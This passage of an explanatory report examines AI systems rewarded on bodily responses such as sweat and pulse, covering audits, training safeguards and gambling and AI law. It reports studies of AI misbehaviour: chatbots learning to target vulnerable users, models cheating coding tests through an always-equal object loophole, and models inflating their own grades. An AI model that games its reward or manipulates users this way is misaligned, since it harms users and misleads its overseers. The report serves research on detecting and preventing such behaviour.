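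Regulators and other customers have raised similar concerns. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question DraftKings and survey how licensed betting companies use AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). The city of Baltimore has sued DraftKings and its rival FanDuel, alleging that they used machine learning to find and exploit vulnerable gamblers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1427*.

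Two more lawsuits concern the design of the apps. *FanDuel and DraftKings Sued in Louisiana Over Betting App Design* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that three New Orleans bettors call the two companies' apps defective products. In Colorado, bettors accuse DraftKings of using a deceptive interface that leads people to place unintended bets during live events, according to Law360's *Online Bettors Target DraftKings Over Shifting Sport Odds*. These are allegations too, and an interface can mislead people without a learning program behind it.

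Betting records can also help protect customers. FanDuel told Congress that in 2025 it introduced a machine-learning system that detects deposits that are out of line with a customer's usual pattern. The system prompts the customer to reconsider the amount or set a limit. If the deposit is far above what the system projected, the customer must do one or the other before going ahead.

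## Detecting provocation

A stronger bodily response does not prove provocation, because good films and music cause one too. Kondoh and colleagues cite studies in which musical chills, which most people welcome, came with more sweating, a faster pulse and wider pupils. Enjoyment can also rise while the bodily response falls. *Improving Challenge/Skill Ratio in a Multimodal Interface by Simultaneously Adapting Game Difficulty* describes a game that adjusted itself to players' bodily signals and performance. Compared with a calibration task of the same length, skin conductance responses, which reflect sweating, fell from 67 to 49 per session, while players' ratings of pleasantness doubled from 4.1 to 8.2.

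An auditor therefore needs other evidence. The tests below start with records that a developer may already have and end with experiments on the agent itself.

### Trends in response and endorsement

The auditor first checks whether endorsement stays flat or falls over training while the bodily response rises. This requires saved versions of the system from several stages of training and a survey whose answers never feed the reward, since an agent rewarded on the answers could learn to influence them. A second sensor that doesn't feed the reward helps rule out tampering.

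Each saved version should be tested on new users, because people's responses change with repeated use even if the system stays the same. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, engagement ratings were 11 points higher for the warm versions than for the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew faster among users of the warm versions. After the four weeks, these users were also keener to seek AI companionship, although their emotional and social health was no better.

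Kirk and colleagues conclude that the quick ratings developers use in training overestimate people's lasting approval. The auditor should therefore survey people weeks later, including those who have stopped using the product. If everyone who dislikes it has left and only current users are surveyed, approval will appear to rise.

By the time an auditor asks people whether they approve of a system's effects on them, the system may have changed what they approve of. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), a simulated recommender scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences it had induced in its users, −0.08 by their original preferences, and −1.09 by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Asking people at the start what they want from the product gives the auditor a second standard. But *Solutions to preference manipulation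 in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that some changes are welcome, and that they can be identified only by learning what people want their preferences to be. For example, someone who hoped to acquire a taste for opera would welcome a playlist that gave them one.

### A randomized comparison

Trends can have outside causes, such as a new competitor or a change in who signs up. To rule these out, the auditor can give randomly chosen users the version saved before optimization. Any difference between the two groups in response or endorsement, beyond chance, then comes from the optimization.

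Another possible control is a playlist or event sequence that the system made for someone else. This shows what personal tailoring adds, but it misses provocation that works on everyone. If a game has learned to play sudden noises, a sequence made for one player will startle another just as well, and the two groups will have similar responses. The auditor needs the older version to detect this kind of provocation.

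Usage records are a poor substitute for an experiment, as Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved for a simple model of choice. Suppose a machine pays out on a share μ of spins. A player recognizes a real win with probability u and mistakes a loss for a win with probability v. The player then behaves as if the machine paid out on a share

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

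of spins. If the machine really pays on 20% of spins, and the player recognizes every win but takes half the losses for wins, ν is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. This player's choices look exactly like those of a clear-sighted player at a machine that pays on 60% of spins. An observer who sees only the choices cannot distinguish the two. With a slot machine, the design sheet would settle the matter, but no such sheet records how much a song is really worth to a listener.

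Biechy and colleagues also proved that intervening helps detect some biases. A long run of forced losses will drive away a clear-sighted player but not one who discounts bad news more heavily the surer they are. The test fails for a player who overlooks some wins but never mistakes a loss for a win, because that player sees forced losses just as a clear-sighted player does.

Research on biofeedback, where people see or hear their own bodily signals, shows that results can be misleading without a control group. In *Electrodermal Activity Biofeedback Alters Evolving Functional Brain Networks in People With Epilepsy*, people trying to relax kept their skin conductance below a target level 71% of the time, but people trying to raise theirs were below the target for about as long, so the 71% figure alone is not evidence that the feedback worked. Among those trying to raise it, skin conductance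 increased by an average of 1% with real feedback and 26% with fake feedback, although the groups did not differ significantly.

*The influence of sham feedback on physiological processing during fear-driven stimulation* (Ehlers, Grimmer and colleagues, 2021) found that sham feedback itself influenced how people regulated their emotions. But giving the control group no feedback would reveal who is in it. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* describes a compromise, in which the control group received feedback computed from the brain recordings of people outside the study. The control in *Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback* (2026) was weaker. Sixteen people flew a simulated aircraft while hearing a heartbeat whose loudness depended on their brain activity. On randomly chosen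 flights they heard a sham version instead, but half of the sham signal was genuine, which could make the real feedback look less effective than it was.

### Known triggers in the content

Next, the auditor searches the system's output for events known to trigger reflexes. Software can flag sudden jumps in loudness. In a gambling game, it can also count near-misses and losses disguised as wins.

These counts need a baseline, since horror games are supposed to contain loud noises and some near-misses happen by chance. The version saved before optimization provides one. If that version played a sudden noise once an hour and the trained version plays one every five minutes, training has favoured the noise.

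This test is easy to run, but it finds only triggers that someone has thought of. The program that Chen and colleagues built to stimulate the amygdala arrived at expressive faces without being directed to them, and an auditor checking for loud noises would have missed them. Language models can help with the search, but they can miss subtle steering, as one did when Williams and colleagues used it as a filter.

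The auditor should test the finished system in the kinds of situation used in training, because inspecting the training data is not enough. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed the replies it flagged as harmful, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful advice from the borderline cases that remained. Outsiders often lack access to the training situations, and Williams and colleagues think this is probably why standard safety tests missed the behaviour.

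### Results for separate groups of users

Averages can hide harm to a small group, such as the 2% of vulnerable users whom the therapy chatbot learned to target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that endorsement rises by 1 point on a 100-point scale for 98% of users and falls by 30 points for the other 2%. The average change is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−30) = +0.38,

so the product seems to have improved. Each person in the small group could lose up to 49 points before the average fell.

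A small sample may include no vulnerable users. For 100 randomly chosen users, the chance of this is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even a large sample is of little use if the auditor looks only at the average score, because the vulnerable users' loss lowers it by only 0.6 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a randomized comparison would need about 17,000 users on each side for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the auditor could identify the vulnerable users, ten on each side would be enough, and 500 users would typically include ten.

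The auditor usually does not know which users the system might be targeting. Trying 50 ways of dividing the users, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, would produce two or three false alarms on average. One remedy is to look for suspicious groups in half of the data and test them in the other half. The most promising divisions use information that the system receives, because the system can't target a trait it has no way of detecting.

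The auditor can also present the same user twice with one detail changed. Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbot two profiles that differed only in the user's character, and it encouraged only the user who seemed easily led. For a system with a sensor, the auditor could replay one session with recordings from a strong responder and then from a weak one.

Kirk and colleagues grouped people by how their own ratings changed over the month and found that 23.0% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About a quarter of people would fall into this group if both trends went up or down purely by chance, so the figure is not alarming by itself. The comparison between randomized groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a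 warm version instead of political topics with a cold one, about one more person did.

### Growing intensity and timing

Responses to a repeated stimulus fade, which is called habituation, so a system rewarded on those responses might make its stimuli stronger, space them out or rotate them. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* lists well-established features of habituation, including that responses fade faster when a stimulus is weak or repeats at short intervals, and partly recover after a rest. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* adds that the fading speeds up over repeated sessions. To check whether a system is adapting to habituation, an auditor needs a dated record of what each person received over several weeks.

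Harmless systems do some of this too. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, modelled a recommender whose users tire of repeated items. An item's reward is b − λs, where b is its reward when fresh, s is how tired of it the user is, and λ is how much that matters. After each round, s becomes

γ(s + u),

where u is 1 if the system has just shown the item and 0 otherwise, and γ is the share of tiredness that carries over. Liu and colleagues proved that if all items have the same b, λ and γ, the best plan is to cycle through them. A playlist that someone loves would rotate its songs in the same way, so rotation proves little.

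The test would be more informative if it compared how quickly sweating and enjoyment recover. Suppose a jump scare can make a player sweat again after ten minutes but is fun only once a day. If the game repeats it every ten minutes, it is probably optimizing for sweating rather than enjoyment.

Growing intensity is more suspicious than rotation, but its absence does not rule out provocation. Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred moderately warm chatbots to the warmest one. A system optimized for engagement could therefore settle at moderate warmth, even if people became attached to it without benefiting.

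### What the agent is aiming at

An agent that pursues its score can behave exactly like one that pursues the designer's goal, as long as the same actions serve both. Højmark and colleagues separate them by training two copies of a language model on conflicting documents about its grader. In their tests of coding style, one set of documents implies that the grader prefers style A while users prefer style B, and the other implies the reverse. They then measure

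gap = share of A when the grader prefers A − share of A when the grader prefers B.

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents must describe the two as conflicting, because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may treat them as the users' preferences too. Højmark and colleagues convey the preferences through documents rather than an instruction, since a capable model may recognize an instruction as a test and give the answer the testers appear to want.

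In tests on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, the method usually identified whom each model was trained to please. But on three of four sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model seemed to side slightly with the grader. The method was also tested on models that had learned to cheat on coding tests through training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In one set of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. A small gap is hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task.

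For a physiological reward, one set of documents could imply that the score rewards sweating while players want calm, and the other set could imply the reverse. This would work only with a model that learns from text. An agent like the one that chose virtual spiders has a table of values and no beliefs about graders. For such agents, the auditor can test the training method by running it in the prisoner's dilemma devised by Krueger and colleagues to see whether it picks up incentives to change its users.

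Another approach is to look for warning signs before the agent misbehaves. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to write programs and based the reward on tests that contained three loopholes. A program could exploit one of them by returning an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. At each stage of training, the researchers questioned the models about a fixed set of programs to see whether they could tell if a program solved the task, predict whether the tests would accept it, and explain how a bad program passed.

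In Beigi and colleagues' main example, these three abilities appeared in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103 of training, and sustained cheating began at about step 164. A combined score for all three crossed its warning level about 40 steps before the sustained cheating began. Versions that cheated less than 5% of the time but had a high score were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later. Beigi and colleagues chose the warning level after seeing the results, so the 40-step lead may not hold for other systems.

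Researchers switched a cheating model to a reward without loopholes. Cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the warning score barely changed. When they brought back the faulty tests, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps. An auditor who checked only the model's behaviour after the switch to the new reward would have considered the problem solved.

To adapt this to a bodily reward, the auditor could collect events that people dislike but that make them sweat, then ask the model whether the player would welcome each event and whether the sensor would register it. Correct answers would not show that the model provokes people, since it could use the same knowledge to avoid startling them. If the model answered more of these questions correctly as training went on, the auditor would have reason to run the other tests more often.

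### Tests on bodily rewards so far

Researchers have tried both tests of an agent's aims on language models doing written tasks, mostly coding, but apparently never on a system with a physiological reward. The closest thing to an audit of such a system is the playlist experiment by Kondoh and colleagues, which randomized the order but included no later survey. Its sample of 20 listeners was also too small for the most important comparison. Given how much their ratings varied, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 9.4 points from the brain updates would require about 70 listeners.

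Barthet and colleagues compared predicted arousal with a separate game score, and so identified the agents that stood still at the start. In their work on generated racetracks, they also reported results by type of player and found that some patterns of arousal were harder to produce in certain types. They could not check in either study whether real players approved.

Other developers have not looked for provocation. The robot in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* earns reward for skin conductance responses when the user looks happy and loses reward for them when the user looks angry. Its designers trained it on 232 recorded steps from games with five people and judged each version by how accurately it estimated its future reward, which would not show whether that reward came from nervous laughter.

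## Preventing provocation: changes to training, products and law

Developers can try to prevent provocation by changing how they train an agent, and regulators can ban product features or restrict the use of bodily data. Nobody appears to have tested the training changes on an agent with a physiological reward, so the evidence for them comes from chatbots, simulations and worked examples.

### Measuring the response without rewarding it

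A developer could record players' sweat to monitor a game but leave it out of the reward. In the invented game with a fair challenge, a near-miss and a sudden loud noise, the agent would then earn no reward for making players sweat. If another reward, such as one for playing time, led the agent to use the noise more, the developer would see the sweating rise. However, the agent could no longer learn from a signal that is easy to collect and arrives at every step.

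*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested a similar separation. Wireheading means taking control of the measurement that produces the reward, so it is closer to sensor tampering than to provocation. Two small language models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles, then graded their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward depended only on how good the answer really was.

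In the first condition, if honest work earns at most r, a model gains at least 1 − r by cheating and awarding itself full marks. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, soon earned about 0.95 for its summaries while their actual quality stayed near 0.05. When the reward was an external score, quality was about 0.20.

Separating the grades from the reward helped but did not make the grades accurate. For summaries, the average grade exceeded the average quality by about 0.92 when grades determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they did not. The excess disappeared only in arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether a company releases them.

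A sweat sensor used only for monitoring still cannot show whether players welcomed the arousal. A company can easily undo the separation between monitoring and reward by accident, for example by releasing whichever version of a game makes players sweat most. An automatic alarm can also undo it. If the game ends a session when sweating passes a limit, and the agent earns reward for playing time, the agent has an incentive to keep the reading below the limit, either by calming the player or by interfering with the sensor.

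Developers could also use a second model to filter harmful episodes out of the training data, as Williams and colleagues did in four ways. One judge model followed a general instruction to look for harm, another applied a written set of principles, and a third rated harm on a five-point scale. In the fourth version, the researchers kept the flagged conversations as examples of what to avoid. No version was clearly best, and using the five-point scale with the negative examples did not combine their benefits. Such filters can also miss subtle steering. In a game, for example, a judge might reject a sudden scream but accept the long silence that makes the next sound more startling.

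### Asking people later

Part of an agent's reward can come from how people later judge the experience. In the worked example, the fair challenge was the best choice in repeated play only when this judgment had a weight of more than about one third.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the timing of the judgment matters a great deal. They trained shopping chatbots to advise customers who needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see which products had it. One version learned from ratings of the conversation alone, and the other from ratings that also considered how the purchase turned out. During training, language models played the customers, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings.

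Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of the two chatbots. Each person decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
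| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product. A developer who looked only at the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by lying, because that rating depends on what the customer expects. Lying about a television's resolution does not change the resolution, so it cannot improve a rating that depends on the outcome. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate, as long as the errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

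That condition is harder to meet when people have played a game for a month, because the game may have changed what they approve of. A simulator would have to predict their later judgment, and an agent could exploit the simulator's mistakes, as the *Pirates* agent exploited the arousal model. Liang and colleagues expect that situations with long chains of consequences will need more adaptive simulations.

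Surveying real people avoids the need for a simulator but provides very little information. An agent that changes something every 20 seconds makes 1,260 choices in seven hours of play. If the player answers one survey a week, there is almost no way to tell which of those choices the player regretted.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Developers of language models commonly penalize a model for moving away from an earlier policy that they trust. The agent then maximises

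average reward − β × drift,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Drift is the average, over the actions the new policy takes, of ln(new probability ÷ old probability). If training finds the best possible policy, the new probability of each action is proportional to

old probability × e^(reward ÷ β).

Suppose the trusted version of the invented game plays the fair challenge 90% of the time, the near-miss 9% and the noise 1%. With the sweat responses from the worked example as rewards, a strong penalty (β = 0.5) lets the noise rise to about 3%. Weaker penalties let it rise to 16% (β = 0.2) or 76% (β = 0.1). The penalty therefore limits the move towards provocation, but its strength has to suit the size of the rewards.

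If training limits an agent to actions that have a nonzero probability under a trusted starting policy, the agent cannot learn any others, however much reward they would earn. For example, it will never learn to play sudden noises if the starting policy never plays them. This protects people even from triggers that nobody has thought of, provided the trusted policy never produces them. The limit gives no such guarantee for a language model, because the model assigns almost every possible sentence some small probability.

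The penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. If players would love a kind of challenge that the trusted policy rarely offered, the penalty would discourage that too. It also does not remove provocation that the trusted policy already contains.

A limit on average drift can miss harm to a small group. Suppose a trusted chatbot gives a harmful answer in one conversation in 1,000, and training makes it always give that answer to the 2% of users who are vulnerable. The drift for those users is ln(1 ÷ 0.001), or about 6.9, but the average over all users is 0.14. A cap of 0.2 on the average would allow this, but the same cap on each conversation would prevent it.

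### Penalizing changes in the person

Carroll and colleagues propose a penalty for changing people's tastes in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The developer uses past records to train a model of how users' preferences change, then simulates how they would change under a new recommender. The developer compares the result with a change that seems safe, such as how preferences would develop if the recommendations were random. The distance between the two is

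D = Σ (value of each chosen item by induced tastes − its value by safe tastes).

For example, if a playlist scores 8 points when judged by the tastes it has given a listener and 3 when judged by the tastes the listener would otherwise have had, D is 5. Subtracting a multiple of D from the reward reduces the system's incentive to change people so that they are easier to satisfy.

A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on the researchers' measure than one that considered only the next choice. The next-choice recommender scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty, and the penalized recommender still attracted engagement. These results come from simulated users, though, and the penalty is deliberately cautious, so it would count against even a welcome change in taste unless the developer had listed that change as safe.

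A developer could adapt the idea to bodily responses by playing users a standard tone at the start and again after a month. The agent would lose reward if they had become jumpier than people using a randomized version of the product. This could discourage an agent from making people permanently easier to startle, but it would not stop the agent from startling them, because a loud noise startles even people whose tastes and sensitivity have not changed.

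### Removing credit for influence

Another approach gives the agent no credit for reward it gains by changing the person. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate it in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) with an agent that can take a long path or a short one. A person stands on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, because that earns the most reward.

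Farquhar and colleagues call the person's position a delicate state, one that the agent should not use as a means to an end. Their method calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does. The agent then gains nothing by pushing the person, so it takes the long path. It can still take the short path if the person is already out of the way. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for subtler states, such as a user's preferences.

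The method is hard to apply to a physiological reward because the sensor measures the person's state. If the designer removes all credit for affecting that state, the three events in the invented game earn the same reward and the agent has nothing to learn from.

The designer could instead protect only the player's sensitivity, by calculating each reward as if earlier play had not changed it. The agent would then gain nothing from the long silence that doubled the response to the next noise. But this calculation also ignores habituation, so every noise would earn the full 0.90, however used to it players had become. That would give the agent more reason to startle players constantly.

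Carroll and colleagues add that a recommender can influence users in undesirable ways even if its designers prevent it from reasoning about how to manipulate users. Removing an agent's incentive to influence a person's state makes it indifferent to that state, so it has no incentive to protect the person either.

Of these five changes, only later endorsement gives the agent information about what people want. But it is slow and easy to get wrong, so a sensible developer would combine it with a small set of events that excludes obvious ways to startle people.

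### Sounds and labels that expose a loss

Product designers can also make a trigger less misleading. *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines* (Dixon, Collins and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 157 people each played 300 spins on one of three versions of a simulator. The standard version played winning sounds after losses disguised as wins, just as it did after real wins. The second was silent after these losses, and the third played a negative sound after both these and ordinary losses.

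The players then saw 20 outcomes and said whether each was a win or a loss. Most players of the standard version classified the disguised losses as wins and considerably overestimated how often they had won more than they bet. Most of those who had heard the negative sound, which is cheap to add, classified the disguised losses correctly and gave accurate estimates.

The physical results were less clear. Sweat responses to disguised losses resembled those to ordinary losses, but the heart slowed about as much as it did after real wins. The Waterloo group had found roughly the opposite in its 2010 experiment, where sweat responses resembled those to wins. Dixon and colleagues conclude that people respond physically to disguised losses as they do to wins, but only the heart recordings in this experiment support that.

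Teaching players is another option. Grant and Provost (2025), in *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines*, trained 24 recreational gamblers to match abstract shapes with words and with pictures of slot-machine results. They taught half the gamblers to match the shape that went with near-misses to the word "loss", and the other half to match it to "almost". Before and after the training, everyone played a simulated machine for virtual credits while a camera tracked their eyes.

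People who had learned "loss" looked towards the misaligned symbol on 6 of 36 near-misses, down from about 11 before training. For those who had learned "almost", the number rose from about 10 to 14. Grant and Provost suggest that therapists could teach gamblers to relabel near-misses in this way. But they tested people immediately after the training and measured gaze, not time spent playing. They do cite an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which people who had learned "almost" were more likely to choose a machine with near-misses than people who had learned "loss".

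### Britain's rules for online slots

A gambling company has little reason to replace a winning jingle with a negative sound, so regulators may have to require such changes. Britain's Gambling Commission required several changes to online slots together in October 2021. According to its *Updates to RTS effective 31 October 2021*, the new rules set a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin and banned autoplay, buttons that speed up the result, and celebrations of returns at or below the stake. Companies also had to show players how much they had spent and how long they had played, and could no longer offer ways to play several games at once.

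The current rules, in the Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)*, still allow a brief sound to indicate the result, so a player who bets 90p and gets 30p back may hear a short tone but no fanfare. Players must release the start button and press it again for every spin, so they can't hold it down with a toothpick, as players in South Carolina did. The Commission's *RTS 7 generation of random outcomes* also forbids replacing ordinary losses with near-misses, the technique that got the company Universal into trouble in Nevada.

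In June 2023 the regulator, the Gambling Commission, published *Assessment of online games design changes*, a before-and-after comparison. Most of its figures on play come from a sample of gambling businesses.

| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Total spins | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
| Average sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
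| Spins with a stake above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts losing over £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

One chart caption in the assessment appears to mislabel the spin totals as play in several tabs or accounts at once. The accompanying text gives them as all the spins in the sample. That description also fits the figures for stakes above £100 before the changes. There were 396,442 of these, stated to be 0.001% of spins, which implies a total in the tens of billions.

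Individual sessions became less intense. If the spin and session figures cover the same businesses, the average number of spins per session fell from about 182 to 155. But people played more sessions, so total spins rose by about 2.5% and revenue from slots kept growing. The number of sessions longer than an hour also rose by about 6%, although their share of all sessions fell.

The Gambling Commission found no evidence that leisure gamblers enjoyed the games less after the ban. This weakens the industry's argument that players enjoy the games for their sounds and speed, at least for the features that Britain banned. But players were no better at keeping to their planned time, and they still found slots easy to get engrossed in.

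The comparison cannot show which rule made a difference, because the rules took effect at the same time and no group of players kept playing the old games. Slower spins alone might explain the fall in spins per session, or people might have stopped sooner because of the spending display.

The before-and-after comparison also cannot show the combined effect of the rules. The Gambling Commission notes that members of the industry's trade body had already adopted many of the changes voluntarily, so the "before" figures include games that followed some of the rules. This would make the effect look smaller than it was. Some companies had also introduced their own maximum stakes, which would reduce large bets even without the new rules. Companies were contacting more customers about safer gambling during the same period, and COVID-19 affected how people gambled. The comparison also sets mostly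 spring and summer months against autumn and winter.

A regulator could learn more by introducing the rules one at a time, on randomly chosen dates for different companies. If one company stopped celebrating losses in March and another in September, the regulator could compare them during the months in between to measure the effect of that change alone.

Britain has since gone further without waiting for such evidence. In January 2025 it extended most of the restrictions to other online casino games, but set the minimum time per game at five seconds instead of 2.5, according to the Gambling Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025*. Poker between players is exempt from this minimum. The government also capped slot stakes at £5 a spin from April 2025, and at £2 for people aged 18 to 24 from May, according to the law firm Wiggin.

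These rules apply to what the player sees and hears, so they would cover a banned feature even if a learning agent had produced it. But a rule against named features doesn't cover new triggers. One broader requirement forbids gambling products from encouraging customers to continue after they have indicated that they want to stop. Many of the companion apps' replies to goodbyes would break such a rule, but this one covers only gambling.

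### Laws on manipulation and bodily data

The European Union's AI Act applies to many more products. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

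The first ban covers techniques that either aim for this effect or produce it, and according to the Act's introductory text, a company need not have intended the harm. This matters for a system that learned to manipulate people without anyone asking it to. The introductory text also mentions brain-machine interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make manipulation easier.

But the ban applies only when a system leads someone to make a harmful decision. A slot game that learned to keep people betting until they lost their savings could well fall under it. A game that startled players to make them sweat probably would not, since being startled is not a decision and usually causes no significant harm.

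The Act also regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. It bans this in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it generally classes such systems as high-risk and requires that people be told when one is in use. Companies that make high-risk systems must document what those systems are designed to optimise. A regulator who asked for that record could learn from it that a system was rewarded when users sweated.

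It is uncertain whether a system trained on sweat readings would count as emotion recognition. A company could argue that its program turns the readings into rewards without inferring any emotion. A regulator could reply that the company uses sweat to measure excitement, which the Act's introductory text lists as an emotion. The regulator's argument seems stronger if the company advertises the game as responding to players' feelings.

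In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws would reach earphones like those Kondoh and colleagues used more easily than a sweat sensor:

- Connecticut covers measurements of the central nervous system, which consists of the brain and spinal cord, so it misses sweat and pulse.
- Montana includes the peripheral nerves but excludes downstream physical effects such as pupil dilation. Sweat would probably fall under the same exclusion.
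- California also includes the peripheral nerves but leaves out information inferred from non-neural data. A company could argue that a sweat sensor measures glands, not nerves.
- Colorado has the broadest list, which includes data about bodily functions, but only if a company uses the data, or intends to use it, to identify people.

All four are privacy laws. They give people some control over who collects their data and how companies use it, but they do not restrict what a program may learn to do with the data once people have agreed. They also offer little protection when a company trains its agent on a response model. McDuff and Kapoor built theirs from the pulse data of only four people. A company could build a model from a few consenting volunteers, train an agent on it, and release the agent to millions of customers who never wear a sensor.

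A bill in the US Congress focuses on product design instead. Representative Becca Balint introduced the *Addictive Design Act of 2026* (H.R. 9948) in the House on July 27, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would ban companies from offering people under 18 an AI chatbot with addictive design features. It defines these as elements designed to mimic human behaviour, build an emotional relationship or keep the user on the chatbot, such as typing bubbles, avatars and conversations that last more than two hours. The penalty would be $5,000 per violation, and a related series of events would count as one violation, so a large company could easily afford it.

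The bill would miss most systems trained on bodily responses, including games, music players and anything sold only to adults. Even with a teenager's chatbot, a company could argue that the behaviour was not "designed for the purpose" because it came from training. A more useful provision would require companies to give data to university researchers working under the bill's grants, with a penalty of up to $10 million for refusing. Those researchers might then be able to run audits that outsiders currently cannot.

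Another House bill, H.R. 9619, comes closer to regulating training. According to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*, it would limit the use of minors' data for training and require companies to design chatbots to reduce compulsive use and emotional dependence. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, helped draft the model legislation behind the bill. The duty to reduce compulsive use could apply whether a designer or a training process caused that use. But this bill is also about chatbots, so a headset that learned to startle its wearer without speaking would probably fall outside both bills.
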